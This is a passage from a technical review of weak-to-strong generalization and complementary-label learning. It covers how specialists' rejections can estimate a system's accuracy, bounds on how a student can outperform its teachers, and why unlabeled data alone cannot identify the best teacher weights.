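The share q falls from 0.900 to 0.890, and the estimate falls from 70% to 67%. The estimate would be 65.6% if the system was right on all 50 questions with wrong rejections, which is more likely when the system knows more than the specialists. A perfect system would score only 95%. If the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, better systems still score higher, so the estimate remains useful for comparing systems.

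Wrong confirmations can do more damage, because most questions go to specialists who should say no. If specialists also wrongly confirm 5% of the incorrect answers they see, 150 of the 1,100 confirmations are wrong, or about 14%. With 16 options, the share rises to about 44%. It may be worth having a second specialist check each confirmation, especially since confirmations are relatively rare.

*CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often real people make mistakes when ruling answers out. The researchers showed crowdworkers a picture and four randomly chosen labels, and asked them to pick any label that was wrong. Across four data sets, the workers mistakenly picked a correct label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time. By comparison, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that about 17% to 18% of ordinary human labels were wrong on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures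 in ten classes.

Ruling out a class therefore produces fewer wrong labels than naming the right one, but the formula magnifies the errors. On the version of CIFAR-10 that Wang and colleagues used, 3.9% of rejections were wrong. If those errors were unrelated to the system's errors, the formula would estimate the accuracy of a 70% accurate system at only 46%. Specialists should make fewer errors than crowdworkers who earned three cents for ten pictures, but none of these experiments measured how many fewer.

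The crowdworkers also showed why the choice of specialist should be random. When a picture showed a vehicle, they tended to rule out animals, which rarely catches a system that confuses cars with trucks. Suppose a system with four options is wrong 30% of the time, but specialists rule out its wrong answers only one time in six instead of one in three. Then q, the share of its answers that are not ruled out, is 0.95, and the estimated accuracy is 85% instead of 70%. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this error, unless specialists decline to judge difficult cases and the remaining rejections are mostly obvious ones.

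### Sending questions to the likeliest specialist

A learned router could send each question to the specialist most likely to confirm it. If the router were right 70% of the time, 70% of the labels would be confirmations, compared with 25% for random choice among four specialists and 6% among 16. This would help training a lot because a confirmation gives the answer, while a rejection may leave 15 possibilities.

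But the accuracy formula would no longer work, because the rejections would come only from questions that the router got wrong. Those questions are probably hard for the AI system too, and the rejected answers would be plausible ones that the system may also have chosen. If the router always asked the owner of the system's own answer, much as co-supervised learning uses the student's guess, the system would have chosen every rejected answer. Then q would be 0, and with four options the formula would give an accuracy of −200%, even if the system were right 70% of the time.

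Counting the confirmations instead gives exactly 70%. If specialists are reliable, asking the one who owns the system's answer measures the system's accuracy with the fewest questions, because one yes-or-no question shows whether the answer is right. The table compares how many such questions each method needs, on average, to match the precision of one ordinary label. "One after another" means asking specialists about the same question until the correct answer is certain.

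| Whom to ask | 4 options, accuracy 0.7 | 16 options, accuracy 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A random specialist, using both kinds of label | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| Specialists one after another | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| The owner of the system's answer | 1 | 1 |

Choosing at random which answer specialists check still has an advantage when there are many systems to compare, as in the search for agent designs. The labels don't depend on any system's answers, so the same set can score every design, whereas labels collected for one system are of little use for scoring another that gives different answers. Asking about the system's own answer also makes specialists judge its most convincing mistakes, which they may be more likely to confirm.

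A router can also favor the most likely specialist while leaving every other specialist some chance of being asked. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) notes that a model can learn from unevenly chosen rejections if the probabilities behind the choices are known. To measure the system's accuracy, one can add up the confirmations of its answers, dividing each by the probability of asking that specialist, so that a confirmation from a specialist with a 10% chance of being asked counts ten times. This estimate is correct on average, but a few heavily weighted confirmations can make it unstable.

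### Training a model on rejections

Wang and colleagues did use human rejections to train a model's parameters. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network, with ten different methods for learning from complementary labels. For comparison, they generated random rejections that were always correct. The table shows the best method's percentage accuracy in each case, on CIFAR-10 and on a related set with 20 classes.

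| Training labels | 10 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Generated rejections | 64.2 | 21.6 |
| Human rejections | 38.1 | 20.3 |

Wrong rejections caused most of the drop in accuracy from generated to human labels. When the researchers removed them from the ten-class data, accuracy came close to the level reached with generated rejections. The best method for human rejections used the actual pattern of the crowdworkers' choices, which the researchers had calculated using correct labels and which would not be available in practice. Without it, no method exceeded 12.1% accuracy on 20 classes.

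Choosing training settings with rejections alone also lowered the final accuracy, by up to about 5 points compared with choosing them by accuracy on an equal number of correct labels. This is a reason for caution about the search for agent designs, which relies on the same kind of estimate but used simulated rejections without errors.

More options make training harder even when every rejection is correct. Wang and colleagues had planned to use 100 classes, but early tests with randomly chosen, always correct rejections produced no useful classifier. According to *CAVA* (2026), current methods still work only up to about 20 classes. A strong pre-trained student might handle more classes, since it may need the labels mainly to identify the task, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues trained one on rejections from real specialists.

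## What unlabeled data can and cannot reveal about whom to trust

Specialists who rule answers out at least provide evidence about the truth, whereas co-supervised learning, RAVEN and ExpertAlign choose among teachers using only the inputs and the models' outputs. The theory of how far this approach can go begins with a single teacher and why its student can outperform it.

### Disagreement and the size of the gain

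Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct number. After training, the student still differs somewhat from its teacher's labels, and they call this remaining difference the misfit. If the student is able to represent the correct function, then

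student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

For example, if the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats every function as a point and assumes that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Training moves the student to the point in the set closest to the teacher. If the correct function is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct function form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct function is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The student's squared error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher.

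A linear layer on top of fixed pre-trained features satisfies the convexity condition. The bound gets looser if the student can only approximate the correct function or sees a limited number of labels. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit.

The teacher with the largest misfit doesn't always produce the best student, because a bad teacher leaves more room for improvement. A teacher with an error of 10 and a misfit of 6 may produce a student with an error of 4, while a teacher with a smaller misfit produces one with an error of 3. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher whose error minus misfit is smallest. They tested this rule with eight weak models on each of three molecular data sets. On two of them, it picked the teacher with the best student. On the third, it picked one whose student had an error of 5.00,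 when the best student had 3.84. The rule also requires correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

Unlabeled data can show how much two models disagree, but not which is right. When the researchers swapped the strong and weak models, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was *worse* than its teacher, so even the direction of the effect depends on the assumption about the student.

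### How a student fills in what its teacher missed

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification with a teacher that may leave some inputs unlabeled. It explains how a student corrects the teacher's wrong labels and how the student learns to label inputs the teacher skipped.

Both explanations rely on neighbors, which are similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a wrongly labeled input has many correctly labeled neighbors. A student that usually gives neighbors the same label can't reproduce the mistake without also mislabeling many of the neighbors, which would increase its training error.

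For the inputs of one class, let α be the teacher's error rate and d the share of the teacher's labels that the student disagrees with. Let ν be the share of inputs for which the student gives some neighbor a different label. Finally, let c measure how well the correctly and wrongly labeled inputs mix. If c is 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labeled inputs that the student might get right must have neighbors among at least 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. Under some further conditions,

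student's error ≤ d + α·(1 − 1.5c) + 2α·ν / (1 − 2α)

When α = d = 0.2, c = 0.8 and ν = 0, the bound is 0.16, so the student is better than its teacher.

The researchers tested this on movie reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurred less often. The rule gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pre-trained language model. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five runs.

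| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error, labeled reviews | Bound | Student's error, unlabeled reviews | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, and the bounds indicated this difference. On reviews containing neither of the rule's two words, the student did far better than guessing. A student that only counts words could have matched the rule perfectly by looking for those two words, but it would then have learned nothing about the other reviews.

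Lang and colleagues consider one teacher, but we can treat a team of specialists as a single teacher that covers several regions. Suppose one specialist labels photographs, another labels sketches, and none can label paintings. If the student's features place a painted wolf near photographed and sketched wolves, the student may still recognize it as a wolf. This wouldn't work if each specialist covered different classes and no specialist covered wolves, because the student would have no correctly labeled wolves to learn from.

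The theory also supports the earlier inference that scattered misroutings do less harm than consistent ones. An occasional wolf sent to the dog specialist has many correctly labeled neighbors. If most wolves go there, more than half of the labels for that class are wrong, and the theorem no longer applies. Specialists may therefore do better to leave examples outside their field unlabeled than to guess, since the student has a chance of inferring the missing labels.

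None of this shows how to choose teachers without correct answers. The researchers needed the true labels to find out which of the teacher's labels were wrong and how well the two groups mixed.

### The errors a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai, directly addresses the choice among several teachers. Let f be the correct function, g_j teacher j's function, and e_j = g_j − f the teacher's error. The student trains on a weighted average of the teachers' labels, where teacher j has weight w_j and the weights sum to 1.

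In the main case, the student can represent only certain functions, and training finds the one closest to its labels. This operation, called a projection, splits each teacher's error in two. The student can represent one part and therefore inherits it. The other part is at right angles to everything the student can represent, so the student filters it out. The student's risk, meaning its average squared error, is then

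student's risk = A + wᵀΓw

A is the risk of a student trained on correct labels. Γ is a table in which the entry Γ_ij is the average product of the errors that the student inherits from teachers i and j. With two teachers, the second term is

wᵀΓw = w₁²·Γ₁₁ + 2·w₁·w₂·Γ₁₂ + w₂²·Γ₂₂

The filtered errors do not appear in the formula, however large they are. Suppose A is 2 and a teacher's squared error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. The student's risk is 3 if it inherits only the smaller part and 6 if it inherits only the larger part, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both cases.

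Weighting teachers by their own accuracy can fail because the student may inherit more of one teacher's error than another's. Suppose two teachers make unrelated errors. Teacher 1 has a squared error of 10, of which the student inherits only 0.1, while teacher 2 has a squared error of 1, all of which the student inherits. The combined labels are most accurate with weights of 1/11 and 10/11, but the student then inherits an error of 0.83. The best weights for the student are 10/11 and 1/11, which reduce the inherited error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large. If no weight is negative, however, the difference between them can't exceed the largest error that the student would inherit from any one teacher.

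The same distinction matters when adding teachers, because more accurate labels from a larger team don't necessarily produce a better student. Let u be an error that the student can represent and v one that it can't, both of size 1. If two teachers have errors u + v and u − v, averaging their labels removes v and halves the squared error from 2 to 1. But the student would have filtered out v anyway, and it still inherits u. If the second teacher's error is instead 2v, adding that teacher can only make the combined labels worse, yet a student trained on that teacher alone would inherit no error.

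### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

Γ depends on the teachers' errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the correct function. Li and Cai use a small example to show whether enough unlabeled data could reveal the best weights in some other way.

Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, which are each +1 or −1. The two teachers are

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v

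The correct function is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. The student can use only u and z, so it drops v after training on either teacher's labels, becoming 2u + z with teacher 1 and −2u + z with teacher 2. The inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are therefore identical in the two worlds.

The risks are easy to calculate because the square of each coin flip is 1 and the product of two different flips averages zero. In the first world, teacher 1's error is

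(2u + z + v) − (u/2 + v) = 1.5u + z

Teacher 1's risk is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. A student trained on teacher 1's labels has error 1.5u + z − v and risk 4.25, so the student is worse than the teacher. The gain, which is the teacher's risk minus the student's, is −1. The other entries in the table are computed the same way.

| | Correct function u/2 + v | Correct function −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
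| Risk of teacher 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from teacher 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Teacher 2's risk | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Risk of teacher 2's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from teacher 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Best weights | (5/8, 3/8) | (3/8, 5/8) |

To find the best weights, give teacher 1 a weight of t and teacher 2 the rest. The student is then (4t − 2)u + z, and its risk in the first world is

2 + (4t − 2.5)²

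The risk is lowest at t = 5/8, where it is 2. The formula with Γ gives the same result. The student inherits 1.5u + z from teacher 1 and −2.5u + z from teacher 2, so Γ₁₁ is 3.25, Γ₂₂ is 7.25 and Γ₁₂ is −2.75. With weights of 5/8 and 3/8, wᵀΓw is 1.27 + 1.02 − 1.29 = 1. A is also 1, because even a student with correct labels can't learn v, and the two terms add up to 2. In the second world, the risk is 2 + (4t − 1.5)² and the best t is 3/8.

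The best weights for either world give a risk of 2 in that world and 3 in the other. Equal weights give 2.25 in both, which is 0.25 above the best. No method that relies on unlabeled data can guarantee a smaller increase, however many inputs it uses or students it trains. Such a method also cannot determine whether teacher 1's gain is positive more reliably than a coin flip.

In this example, the more accurate teacher also produces the better student, but unlabeled data do not show which teacher is more accurate. Gain would be a poor guide, because in each world the teacher with the gain of 3 produces the worse student.

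The problem remains even if the student can represent the correct function. If that function is either u/2 or −u/2, A is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the theory of Charikar and colleagues, so the gain is known without labels. But the best weights are still 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other.

### What a few correct labels add

Most of what is needed to compare two sets of weights is already visible. Let s and s′ be the students that they produce. Then

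risk of s − risk of s′ = average of s² − average of s′² − 2 × average of f·(s − s′)

Only the last average involves the correct function f. In the example, students with different weights differ only by a multiple of u, so the one missing number is the average of f·u, which is 1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second. A sample of correct labels provides an estimate. With n labels chosen at random, the expected loss from using the estimate is 1/n, so five labels are enough to do better on average than equal weights. (If these two functions were known to be the only possibilities, a single label would settle the matter, because they give opposite answers to every input.)

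To find out whether the student beats its teachers, we need a different number, the average of f·v, because v is the part of the labels that the student does not learn. The labels can therefore be enough to answer one question but not the other.

With m teachers, choosing the weights requires at most m − 1 missing numbers, however many features the student has. If the average squared label is at most V for every input, Li and Cai show that n correct labels can keep the expected loss below

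V·(m − 1) / n

For eight teachers and labels of +1 or −1, V is 1, and 140 correct labels keep the expected loss to 0.05. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. One could train a separate student on each teacher's labels, then use the correct labels to decide how to weight the students' outputs. For a linear student, this is equivalent to training one student on the weighted labels. It also measures the students' performance, which is what matters, rather than the teachers' own accuracy.

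Training the student directly on the correct labels may mean estimating hundreds of numbers instead of seven. In a simplified Gaussian setting, Li and Cai find that the weak teachers are worth using as long as correct labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and some mixture of the teachers is reasonably good. With more labels, the teachers' remaining errors limit the student more than the shortage of labels does.

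Knowing how the teachers learned can reduce the number of labels further. Suppose each teacher is the best possible fit to the correct answers using its own features. Its output is then the part of the correct function that those features can express, and the only unknown part is what none of the teachers' features can express. The number m − 1 in the formula shrinks to a measure of how much the differences between the students depend on that unknown part. If they don't depend on it at all, we can find the best weights without any correct labels.

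Well-trained teachers do not guarantee this, though. Suppose teacher 1 sees only u, teacher 2 sees only v, and the correct function is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. Both teachers learn their part perfectly and have a risk of 5 in either case. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z, so training on either teacher's labels also changes how it responds to z. If weights cannot be negative, it is best to rely entirely on teacher 1 in one case and entirely on teacher 2 in the other. The right choice gives the student a risk of 4.83, the wrong one 7.50 and equal weights 6.00.

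Exact training rules are also unrealistic for neural networks trained on limited data, and human experts have none. One could instead assume that each teacher's error is unrelated to what the student learns from the other teachers. With at least three teachers and some further conditions, unlabeled data then determine everything about the best weights except a single number, and estimating that number doesn't get harder as teachers are added. But unlabeled data can't confirm the assumption, and copies of one network probably violate it because they share many mistakes.

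All the experiments in the paper use artificial data. They mainly confirm the calculations. For example, raising the number of missing quantities from two to eight made the loss 4.0 times as large. Finding a single best teacher was much easier than finding the best mixture. With 512 teachers and the same number of labels, the expected loss was about 70 times as large when the best choice mixed all the teachers as when it was a single teacher. In one constructed team, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were strongly structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. Li and Cai leave open how large the difference is for real teachers.

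Randomly chosen labels may miss rare kinds of input. A domain that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing at all among 100 labels. This matters especially for specialists, because those labels would provide no evidence about the specialist that covers the missing domain. Collecting some labels from each known domain would avoid the problem.

### From fixed weights to routing

The formulas apply to squared error, a linear student and one fixed weight per teacher. RAVEN's image experiments use fixed weights but a different loss, and co-supervised learning chooses a different teacher for each input. Language models whose parameters are all trained fit the theory even less. For these cases, nobody has proved how much a wrong choice of teacher or weights increases the student's error, or how many correct labels would prevent that choice.

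The basic impossibility result applies to all of them because it relies on none of those assumptions. If two different sets of true labels are consistent with the same inputs, teachers and student, any method that uses only these must behave the same way in both cases. Suppose one specialist labels a picture "wolf", another labels it "dog", and the student leans toward "dog". Those outputs could be the same whichever animal the picture shows. Choosing the teacher that agrees with the student therefore isn't guaranteed to find the better one, whether the method chooses once for the whole data set or separately for each picture.

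The two-worlds example shows how relying on agreement can fail. With equal weights, the student is z, and both teachers are at a squared distance of 5 from it. Suppose a simplified version of RAVEN always shifts weight toward the closer teacher and retrains the student. If teacher 1 gets slightly more weight by chance, the student moves closer to it, so the rule gives teacher 1 still more weight, until it has all of it. The student's risk is then 4.25 in the first world and 8.25 in the second, compared with 2.25 for equal weights. The rule does worse than equal weights here even when it settles on the better teacher.

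Actual results have been better than this. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the teacher that was most accurate on the new data, and learned routing on ImageNet achieved about two-thirds of the oracle's gain in label accuracy. These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for every possible truth but not success on particular tasks. A student pre-trained on many images is more likely to favor "dog" when the picture shows a dog. Its guess is evidence only because its pre-training fits the task, which unlabeled data can't confirm.

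RAVEN finds accurate teachers, but it is unclear whether it finds the most valuable ones. Testing this would require training a separate student on each teacher's labels and checking whether RAVEN gives the most weight to the teacher whose student performs best.

Routing by domain could still use a few correct labels. With eight teachers and six known domains, a separate set of weights for each domain would have 6 × 7 = 42 missing numbers instead of 7. Li and Cai do not cover this case, but the same algebra applies to a linear student, so the number of labels needed should grow roughly in proportion.
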